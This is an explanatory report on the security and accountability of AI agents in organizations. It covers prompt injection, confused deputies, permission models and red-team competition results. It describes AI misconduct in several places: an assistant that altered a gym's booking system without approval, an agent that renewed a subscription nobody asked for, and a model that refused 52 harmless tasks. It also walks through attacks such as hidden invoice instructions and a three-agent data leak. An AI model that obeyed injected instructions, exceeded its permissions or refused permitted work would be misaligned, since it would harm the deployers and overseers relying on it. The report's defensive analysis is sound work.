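# Security and accountability of AI agents inside organizations: the effects of autonomy, memory, permissions and communication between agents

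## AI agents in organizations and the terms of security and accountability

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so it can act over several steps towards a goal. The tools may search a database, run code, send an email or move money. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same definition but warns that researchers have not agreed on one. Programmers were the first to adopt agents, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool use that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sampled from its business customers. Customer service, sales and finance each accounted for a few percent at most.

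An AI agent can change a file or empty an account by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake has such effects only if somebody acts on it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent observes, reasons, acts, and uses the result in its next decision, so one bad input can affect many later steps.

Agent security concerns what an attacker or an error can reach through an agent. An agent's attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can influence or enter the system, includes every email, web page and document it reads. Accountability is the duty of a person or organization to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Government agencies now treat the two subjects together. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners in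 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, lists accountability as one of five classes of risk, alongside privilege, design and configuration, behavior, and structure.

### One invoice, step by step

In an invented but ordinary case, a manufacturer runs an assistant that handles supplier invoices. A packaging supplier emails an invoice for $4,200. The assistant reads the email, looks up the supplier's record and finds that the amount matches a purchase order. It calls a payment tool, which transfers the money. It saves a note that this supplier now bills on the first of the month. Then it messages a second agent, which keeps the company's cash forecast.

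**Autonomy** is how far an agent acts without a person approving or directing each step. With the same model and tools, the manufacturer could have a clerk answer an approval prompt (a request to allow or refuse the agent's next action) before every payment, only before payments above $10,000, or never. For this reason, Anthropic treats autonomy as a trait of a deployment, shaped by the model's behavior, the user's way of supervising and the product's design. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks whole systems from level 0, a single fixed response, to level 4, continuous planning, acting and learning, which it describes as hard to audit. The invoice assistant would be at level 2 if it followed preset steps and at level 3 if it planned its own. These levels are useful for comparing products, but they combine how much the software plans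 for itself with how closely people watch it, which a company can set separately.

**Persistent memory** is stored text that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. A note about a supplier's billing dates is harmless, but if the note contained a false bank account number, the agent would read it again with every later invoice from that supplier, perhaps long after somebody had deleted the email that planted it.

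**Delegated permission** is access that a person or organization gives an agent so that it can act on their behalf. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. It calls the entity that receives permissions a principal, which is therefore "the unit of accountability". This scheme is hard to apply to agents. If an invoice assistant signs in with a clerk's account, the bank's records show that the clerk made the payment. If the assistant has its own account, the records show a piece of software, which cannot repay the money or be dismissed, so someone must record in advance which person is responsible for that account.

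**Inter-agent communication** covers the messages, files or shared storage through which one agent influences another. The forecasting agent never saw the supplier's email, but it acts on the invoice assistant's interpretation of it. Baek and colleagues point out that long chains of delegation can obscure who originally authorized an action, and several agents together may reach what none could reach alone.

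Two open standards cover the connections in this example. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to outside tools and data, here the supplier records and the payment tool. The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with each other. According to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, Google and its partners launched it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it.

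The system should keep a **runtime log**, a record of what an agent read, reasoned, called and changed while it ran. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity. That may mean logging the model's full input and output as well as every use of a tool. Failed calls deserve attention too, since an attacker will probably need several tries. A log that recorded only a $4,200 payment would not show why the agent made it.

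### Why a model does not reliably separate data from instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds invisible text telling the system to approve the application, and the system may comply. A dishonest supplier could similarly add a line to an invoice requesting payment to a different account.

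Databases once had a problem that looks very similar, called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command. Engineers have largely fixed it with parameterized queries, which set in advance which part of a request is the command, so that the database engine can never execute the rest. David C warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. A model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. That process has no equivalent of the database engine's distinction between a command and a value.

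Developers try to show a model where each stretch of text comes from by labeling it as the system's, the user's, a tool's or the model's own. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, identified the source of text by how it sounded rather than by its label. The researchers used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label, and then ran them on a short conversation about gardening. The probes gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning when the labels were correct, and 83 percent when all labels were removed. When the researchers labeled the entire conversation as the user's words, the probes still gave the same passages an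 85 percent probability of being reasoning and only 2 percent of being user text.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where they measured the most. This correlation could have other causes, but in a separate set of attacks, the researchers reworded the injected text to keep its argument and remove its resemblance to a trusted role, and the success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent.

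Whether anyone can close the gap completely depends on how the model is built. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that place instructions and data in one shared space of embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens, and do nothing to enforce a separation. The proof does not cover models without this condition, and Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the model at this point by applying an orthogonal rotation to the embedding of every data token. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the words of an email keep their relations to one another, but "pay" in an email no longer has the same embedding as "pay" in an instruction. Models trained this way separated instructions from data substantially better, lost no performance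 and held up better on tests of prompt injection, though these results do not guarantee security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model.

An invoice is both data and a request for money, so an assistant that ignored every request in its incoming mail could not pay invoices. The position paper argues that agents often ought to follow instructions they come across during a task, and that a deterministic mechanism should decide when this is safe. In practice, this means ordinary code outside the model that gives the same answer for the same input.

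### Confused deputies and least privilege

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write files in its own directory so it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named that file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it, and the billing information was lost.

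Hardy asks who is to blame. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler its license. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company and no way to keep the two apart. The invoice assistant is in the same position. A fraudster who cannot move money out of the manufacturer's account can write to the assistant, which can move it.

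Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorizes access to it, so that users can hand over only the access they have. This works for the compiler but would not be enough for the invoice assistant, because the model still chooses which of its tokens to use and an email can influence that choice. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organizations to limit the damage, and to abandon a use case if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

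**Least privilege** is a long-standing rule for limiting damage that gives each user or program only the access its task needs. Engineers often enforce it with a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The rule is hard to apply to agents because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, an agent's job changes with each request. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. For an agent, a person or program must work out the right permissions from a request in ordinary language, and small mistakes can expose data. In one case from the paper, the coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its makers had let one network command run without approval, and hidden instructions could use it to leak a developer's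 secret keys.

David C recommends a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Taken strictly, this forbids the invoice assistant as described, since a supplier has no right to make payments from the manufacturer's account. The manufacturer could instead have a model with no access to money read the email and extract the invoice number and amount. Ordinary code would then check them against the purchase order and pay only the account already on file. This is much safer, but it gives up some of the flexibility the manufacturer wanted from an agent.

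### Attribution, accountability and liability

Suppose the $4,200 goes to a fraudster. **Attribution** means establishing which agent, step and instruction caused the outcome. A good log might trace the payment to a note in the assistant's memory, and the note to an email from three weeks earlier. **Accountability** concerns who should have prevented the loss and who should now make it good, which the log does not establish. **Liability** is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce, and it depends on the jurisdiction. A company may know which step failed and still dispute whose fault it was, or it may refund a supplier without finding out what went wrong.

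Five parties might have to answer.

| Party | In the invoice case | What that party controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | The clerk who sets the assistant its tasks | The request, and any approvals |
| Owner | The head of accounts, whom the company has put in charge of the agent | Its permissions, memory and supervision |
| Deployer | The manufacturer, which puts the agent to work | Whether to use an agent at all, and under what rules |
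| Provider | The company or companies that supply the model or agent | The model's training, built-in safeguards and default settings |
| Attacker | The fraudster | The hidden instruction |

The attacker is the most obvious party to blame but often the hardest to find, and some incidents have no attacker. ABC News reported in August 2026 that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. ASD (2026) observed that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not undo it. Attribution is easy enough in such a case, but it is less clear whether the user, the assistant's provider or the gym whose system accepted the change owes the other customer an explanation.

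Baek and colleagues treat accountability as a security property of an agent, alongside older properties such as confidentiality. Consequential actions should remain observable and attributable, and supervisors should keep the information and authority they need to stop unsafe behavior. On this view, an intruder who erases the invoice assistant's log has done harm even if no money moves.

### What each kind of evidence can show

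Claims about agents rest on very different kinds of evidence. A proof holds for every system that meets its assumptions, but only for those. A controlled experiment can isolate a cause because researchers change one thing, such as an agent's access to a payment tool, and hold the rest steady. However, in the 22 attack studies with public materials that Baek and colleagues examined, most of the evidence concerned single agents, and much less concerned groups of agents or harm that builds up over time. Simulations, such as an invented company staffed by agents, show what can happen but not how often. Measuring frequency requires logs from agents at work, but these logs omit some details. Anthropic could count its customers' tool calls but could not tell whether a financial trade had gone through or whether an apparent data theft was a security test. An incident shows real damage, but usually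 with an incomplete record and nothing to compare it with. Surveys show what firms say about their agents, which depends on what they have noticed and are willing to admit.

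## How the four properties change what can go wrong: theoretical accounts

A fraudulent email to the invoice assistant does damage only if the assistant acts on it, and each of the four properties changes how the email can lead to damage. Autonomy removes checkpoints, such as a clerk who approves every payment. Without the clerk, a false account number has to get past only the assistant, and more payments may follow before anyone checks.

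Persistent memory lets one bad input take effect later, and it can weaken an approval prompt. A clerk asked to approve a payment based on a poisoned note in the agent's memory sees an account number from the company's own files, with nothing to show that an outsider supplied it.

An agent's delegated permissions determine how much damage it can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, proposes a measure called the maximum completed effect, which is the most serious outcome an agent can bring about before it needs another independent decision. A limit of $10,000 per payment does not cap this effect at $10,000, because an agent could make thirty payments of $9,000 overnight. Requiring approval before the last step also leaves some risks in place. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves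 each reply before it goes out. The approval cannot undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop a leak through another route available to the agent.

Messages between agents join powers that their owners had kept separate.

### A thousand unreviewed actions

Suppose each unreviewed action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, and the chances are independent. The probability that 1,000 actions all pass without harm is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one harm is about 63 percent. For n actions with a chance p each, it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A reviewer who caught nine in ten harmful actions would lower p to 0.01 percent and the chance of at least one harm to about 9.5 percent. The nine in ten figure is an assumption, and only experiments can show how many harmful actions people really catch.

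It is doubtful that an agent's actions fail independently of one another. In the action loop that Baek and colleagues describe, each result feeds into later decisions, so one poisoned note could corrupt every payment to a supplier. All the actions also come from the same model, so wording that causes one wrong action will probably cause another.

In an extreme case, a poisoned note makes all 1,000 of a week's actions harmful in one week out of every 1,000, and nothing goes wrong in the other weeks. Each action still has a 0.1 percent chance of harm, and the average is still one harmful action a week. But the chance of any harm in a given week is now 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent, and when harm does occur, all 1,000 actions are harmful. A company that knows only its average error rate cannot tell whether its errors are scattered or clustered. Scattered errors require checks on individual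 actions, while clustered ones require a limit on total losses and a way to stop the agent quickly.

The 0.1 percent figure can also vary. It may be accurate for ordinary invoices but a poor guide when an attacker chooses the input and can try again.

### Three agents with harmless permissions

A company runs three agents. The first reads email from outside, the second reads customer records, and the third can send email outside. An outsider who controls only the first agent gets no data, because that agent can neither read customer records nor send anything out. The second agent doesn't read text from outsiders, and the third has no access to confidential data.

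If the agents can exchange messages, an outsider can obtain customer details without any agent exceeding the access its owner gave it. The outsider sends an email containing a hidden request for the details. The agent that reads email includes the request in its summary, the records agent answers it as if a colleague had asked, and the agent that sends email mails the answer to the outsider.

This leak needs two channels, one from the email reader to the records agent and one from the records agent to the sender. Each of n agents can send to n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) possible directed channels, or 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. Someone who reviews the ten agents one at a time may never look at the 90 channels. Routing every message through one of the ten agents would cut the number to 18, but the company would have to watch that agent closely because it would handle text from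 all the others. The count exaggerates the danger where a channel can carry only fixed fields, such as an amount and a date, because they leave little room for a hidden instruction.

### Rules that count an agent's powers

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is named after the three powers in this example: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, warns against combining them and points out that an attacker can use almost any outgoing connection, including a request to load an image, to carry the data away.

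Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data could leave. This supports the idea that removing one power is enough, at least against data theft. But no vendor can do the same for a customer who combines tools from several makers, as the Model Context Protocol encourages. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95 percent of attacks, because that rate is unacceptable in web security.

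Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties within one session should not run on its own, and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than the third power in Willison's trifecta because it includes changing state. For example, Meta's rule covers a fraudulent payment that leaks no data, but the trifecta does not.

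Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant. Its developer could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, remove B by keeping it away from private data, or restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. The invoice assistant has all three properties, so under this rule a person or another reliable method must check its payments.

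Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Memory and messages between agents create two more gaps. Meta treats a new session as a clean start because the model begins with an empty context window, but an agent with persistent memory can save an attacker's instruction in one session and read it in the next. Each of the three agents above has only one of the properties, so they all satisfy the rule if a company applies it to each agent separately. To close this gap, the company would have to apply the rule to the connected group.

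Meta's example of an internal coding agent illustrates the same difficulty. That agent has B and C, and its developers keep A out by filtering data by author. When the email reader summarizes a stranger's message, the summary's author is an internal agent, so the filter works only if the summary also records where its content came from.

### Checking the group before it runs

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats the connected group of agents as the unit to check. Least privilege concerns what one identity can access, while least autonomy concerns what becomes possible when an agent's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence. Parisel gives two reasons why reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss this. The first is gatekeeping, in which an agent may be unable to open a payroll file but able to approve another agent's access to it. The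 second is composition, which means that an agent's reach includes what it can get other agents to do.

The method starts from a tree of the company's resources, with the whole company at the root and individual files and queues at the ends of the branches. If the branches of two resources meet at depth D, the distance between them is 2^−(2D+1). This gives 1/2 for resources that meet only at the root, 1/8 for those that meet one level down and 1/32 for those that meet two levels down. The method multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 and 2 to raise it for sensitive resources. Parisel calls the product the blast radius of a pair of actions, a measure of how far across the company the pair reaches.

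The next step is to map which agents can influence which others. Two agents have a meeting point if there is something one writes and the other reads, or if they share a direct message channel. An arrow runs from one agent to another if they have a meeting point and the largest blast radius between their relevant actions reaches a threshold the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

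A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains a pair of actions whose blast radius exceeds a set budget.
- The company has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No two agents form a forbidden combination. It is forbidden for an agent to influence another whose access it can also approve, or to influence the agent that approves its own access. Influence must also not connect areas that company policy keeps apart.

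In one of Parisel's cases, a finance agent requests the release of a document and writes supporting evidence to a queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release the document. The blast radius between them is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219, which just meets the threshold for an arrow. Both agents stay well below the budget of 0.5, and the company has allowed the arrow. The pair still fails, because the agent requesting the release can shape the evidence for it. An auditor would recognize this as a failure to separate duties, which would not show up in either agent's permissions alone.

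Parisel proves two modest mathematical results. The first is that the blast radius behaves as a consistent distance between resources. The second is that lowering the threshold or adding agents to a group never makes a forbidden combination disappear, so a more cautious setting can add false alarms but will not miss a problem that a looser setting would find.

The check would catch the three-agent leak if the company had listed customer records and outside email as areas to keep apart, and had set the threshold low enough. But it might also catch too much, because Parisel treats every message channel as running both ways, on the grounds that a reply can carry instructions as easily as a request. If ten agents can all message one another and every pair reaches the threshold, each agent's effective autonomy is that of the whole company, and the check would rate careful and careless permissions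 the same.

The theory also leaves out time, the order of actions and conditional approvals. The blast radius between reading a file and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource. Parisel presents a positive result as a reason to review a configuration, not as evidence of an attack, and illustrates the method on an invented company. It is still unclear how many of the method's warnings would be useful in a real company.

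### Narrowing authority at each handover

In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) of Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania describe a way to control agents while they run. They represent an agent's authority as a policy with seven parts. When one agent calls another, the call runs under a combination of both policies that takes the stricter value of each part. An invented call from the invoice assistant to the forecasting agent shows how this works.

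| Part of the policy | Invoice assistant | Forecasting agent | The call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security profile | High | Medium | High |
| Tools | Read ledger, make payment | Read ledger, update forecast | Read ledger |
| Memory it may use | Suppliers | Suppliers, payroll | Suppliers |
| Remaining budget for computing | $3 | $5 | $3 |
| Duty to save partial work | None | Save a draft at half the budget | Save a draft at half the budget |
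| Human approval | Not required | Required | Required |
| Records to keep | Tool calls | Data sources | Tool calls and data sources |

The main result is that the combined policy is at least as strict as each of the originals, and that no looser policy would satisfy both. The proof covers each part of the policy separately. For example, the tools that two agents share are a subset of each agent's tools, and the smaller of two budgets exceeds neither. The same holds at every further call, so an agent cannot gain a tool or escape an approval by passing work down a chain, however long.

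Budgets need an extra rule. If the assistant has $3 left and calls three agents at once, a limit of $3 on each call would allow $9 of spending. Tripathi and colleagues therefore require that the amounts set aside for all the calls, plus what the caller keeps, total no more than the caller had.

The table also shows that the rule blocks useful work. The forecasting agent can no longer update the forecast, which is its whole job, because the invoice assistant does not have that tool. To get the work done under a strict reading of the rule, the company would have to give the assistant every tool its helpers might need. In the three-agent case, the rule blocks the leak because the email reader and the records agent have no tools in common. But it also blocks legitimate requests from the email reader, and if the company responds by giving one coordinating agent all three powers, it recreates the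 lethal trifecta.

The guarantees hold only if the system's facts are correct. Tripathi and colleagues split the chance of wrongly allowing an unsafe action into the chance that the system's facts are wrong, for example because it classified a confidential document as public, and the chance that it makes the wrong decision from correct facts. The algebra addresses only the second. In their evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8 percent of events that broke policy, and agents still completed 86.9 percent of tasks. The algebra also checks what agents write to memory for properties such as ownership, confidentiality and how long the note may last, but these checks would not show that a supplier's new account number is false.

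### Permission for effects instead of tools

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes that companies authorize an agent's effects rather than its tools, because permission to use an email tool does not determine which email the agent may send, or to whom. An effect is an action on a resource, with its recipients and, where it matters, an amount. Before the agent makes a plan, a person or organization issues a grant that lists the effects allowed for the task. Each tool comes with a signed contract that lists every effect a given call could have. Code outside the model allows the call only if the grant includes all of those effects.

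From this they prove that data cannot widen an agent's authority. Every effect of a call is in the tool's contract, and a call is allowed only if the grant covers everything in that contract, so no effect can fall outside the grant. Suppose the grant allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, and a document it reads tells it to copy in Bob. Even if the model is completely fooled, the code refuses the call because sending the summary to Bob is outside the grant.

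The proof requires contracts that list every effect and a check that no effect can bypass. Wei and Xiong concede that listing every effect is hard for other companies' services, whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. They have not measured how the model performs in operation. Their guarantee also does not stop an attacker from choosing among the effects that the grant allows. For example, if the invoice assistant may pay up to $5,000 to "the account on file", and a fraudster has already put a false account number in the file, the grant allows the payment.

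Listing a tool's effects does help with mistakes that involve no attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. Even if the vendor is approved and the price is within the limit, renewing the subscription creates a new legal commitment, which nobody asked the agent to make. A permission to make payments would allow the renewal, but one that covered only existing invoices would block it, provided the tool's contract listed new legal commitments among its effects.

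### Lists of threats

Security teams usually work from lists of what can go wrong. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of software weaknesses, publishes a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, which OpenAI cites. OpenAI's own list has eight classes of risk, several of which correspond closely to the four properties: context and memory poisoning to persistent memory, identity and delegation abuse to permissions, and runaway or cascading execution to autonomy and communication between agents. The list also includes tampering with controls and audit records.

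Threats that combine several problems are hard to classify in a flat list. For example, an instruction can arrive through a tool, stay in memory and cause an unauthorized payment a month later, and a team could reasonably file this under three headings. Baek and colleagues, who reviewed 66 studies, instead give each threat four sets of labels: the parts of the system it affects, the boundaries it crosses, the security properties it violates, and the kinds of agent in which researchers have tested it. The last set is useful because practitioners' lists can include threats that no one has tried on a working agent. The labels do not record the order of events or what caused them, so they cannot replace a worked scenario.

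### Inherited failures or a new kind of insider

People who deploy agents disagree about whether these risks are new. *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026, in TechRadar) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. According to Centric Consulting, that access builds up because companies copy permissions from one employee to the next, people keep their old access when they change jobs, and nobody reviews files that somebody once shared "temporarily". These mistakes did limited harm while finding the files took effort, but an agent can find those files in seconds.

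On the other side, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asks companies to treat models as insiders who may err or be compromised. His *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) argues that engineers could trace the behavior of older software to a specific line of code but cannot do this with a model, so the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside it. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven rules in the essay. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) had already warned that some agents might turn against the companies using them. Wei and Xiong likewise call the agent "a talented, corruptible employee", and they give a more exact reason for thinking it new, which is that earlier access control assumed trusted code fixed what a program would ask for, while an agent decides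 this as it runs.

The two sides disagree about where a company should look first, but their positions are closer than their headlines suggest. Nadella writes "This isn't new!" about the remedies, which include establishing identity, limiting privileges and logging activity. Cosgrove and Centric Consulting could accept that an agent is an unusual kind of user without changing their argument.

The calculation with 1,000 actions partly supports both sides. The same arithmetic applies to clerks and old batch software, and cleaning up permissions would reduce the harm from each error but do little to reduce the number of errors. With conventional software, a tester who finds the faulty rule can correct it and expect the same input to work from then on. An agent may handle an invoice correctly on Tuesday and misread a similar one on Wednesday, so the company needs limits that work even when nobody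 can predict the error.

The three agents are harder to explain on the view that risk is only inherited. Each has exactly the permissions its job requires, none of them copied from a former employee or left in place by mistake, so a review of access rights would find nothing to correct. Part of the underlying problem is old. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and according to Parisel, the question of how permissions can combine goes back to 1970s work on operating systems. The difference with agents is that an ordinary sentence in an email can set off such a combination, even when no program has a flaw and no employee is dishonest.

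The comparison with insiders is imperfect in this case too. Companies that monitor insiders look for people who behave oddly, but here each agent does its normal work. Checking the agents one by one would miss the leak, as a permissions review does, unless somebody also followed the messages between them. Employees also differ, so a trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next, but it may work on all three agents if they are built on the same model.

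## Experiments on permissions and human approval

The theories do not establish what share of harmful actions a human or automated checker stops in practice. Before testing checkers, researchers measured how often hidden instructions take over an agent without one.

### From AgentDojo to public competitions

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 97 tasks in simulated email, messaging, travel and banking accounts. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The researchers created 629 test cases by pairing the tasks with attackers' goals, such as moving money to another account, and hiding matching instructions in data the agent would read. After each run, code checked the accounts to see whether the agent had finished the user's task and whether it had met the attacker's goal. A language model used as the judge instead might have been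 misled by the same hidden text.

The models of the time solved fewer than 66 percent of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25 percent of cases. This rate fell to 8 percent when a second program screened the data for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task too.

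AgentDojo's first attacks were generic. A harder test is a person who can watch an attack fail and try another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long competition that offered $171,800 in prizes for making 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every targeted behavior. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. This difference matters to a company whose agent reads invoices from strangers, even if strangers can't chat with it. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

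*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors could see the whole conversation in advance, which few real attackers can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. But successful attacks continued at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, and even Opus 4.5 was compromised in 13 of 37 scenarios.

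Attackers are more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. In late 2025, The Decoder reported results for Opus 4.5 from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran both competitions. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts were independent, that chance would be 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after 100. The gap suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios but keep failing in others, even after many attempts.

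Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent for fifteen, compared with 3.1 and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier, a security specialist, still considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. These scores come from a newer benchmark, which according to TechFeed replaced the one from the 2025 competition because Claude models had almost stopped failing it.

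The AgentDojo benchmark is also dated. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted it for groups of agents and found that none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 36.1 percent succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. They warn that the GPT-5.5 result may hold only for the attacks in the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks.

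### People and a classifier judge the same commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every command and file change. Its newer "auto mode" sends each tool call to a classifier, a separate model that blocks actions if they look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

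Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two kinds of check. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

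Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

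Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have stopped six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the two kinds of check had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, rather than six. Testers were therefore less likely to refuse the dangerous commands that the classifier missed than the ones it blocked, possibly because some dangerous commands are hard for either to distinguish from harmless ones.

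Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. The decline in the testers' rate fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them. But fatigue may not be the whole explanation, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. It also cannot explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in a session.

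The earlier calculation for 1,000 actions assumed that review catches nine in ten harmful actions, and these rates can replace that assumption. Without review, the chance of at least one harm was 63 percent. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of harmful actions lowers that chance only to about 58 percent, and one who catches 5 percent lowers it to about 61 percent. A classifier that catches 89 percent lowers it to about 10 percent. These figures assume that the harmful actions are as recognizable as the ones in the study.

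### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did well in it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer whose own database was at stake would probably read more carefully. But even if developers at work caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would catch about 54 percent, still far below the classifier's 89 percent.

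A more serious weakness is that Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the commands in this study. A catch rate means little without one, because refusing every command would catch all the dangerous ones but also block all useful work. The dangerous commands were also clearly dangerous, so they are a poor guide to actions that are wrong only because of some fact about the company, such as who owns a file.

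In August 2026, Willison pointed to the remaining 11 percent, the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. He had earlier dismissed filters advertised as catching 95 percent of attacks. He still accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions every few steps, because confirmation fatigue is real. Deliberate attacks worried him more than accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. On attacks, he wanted more independent confirmation, and he preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

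### Smaller numbers of clearer prompts

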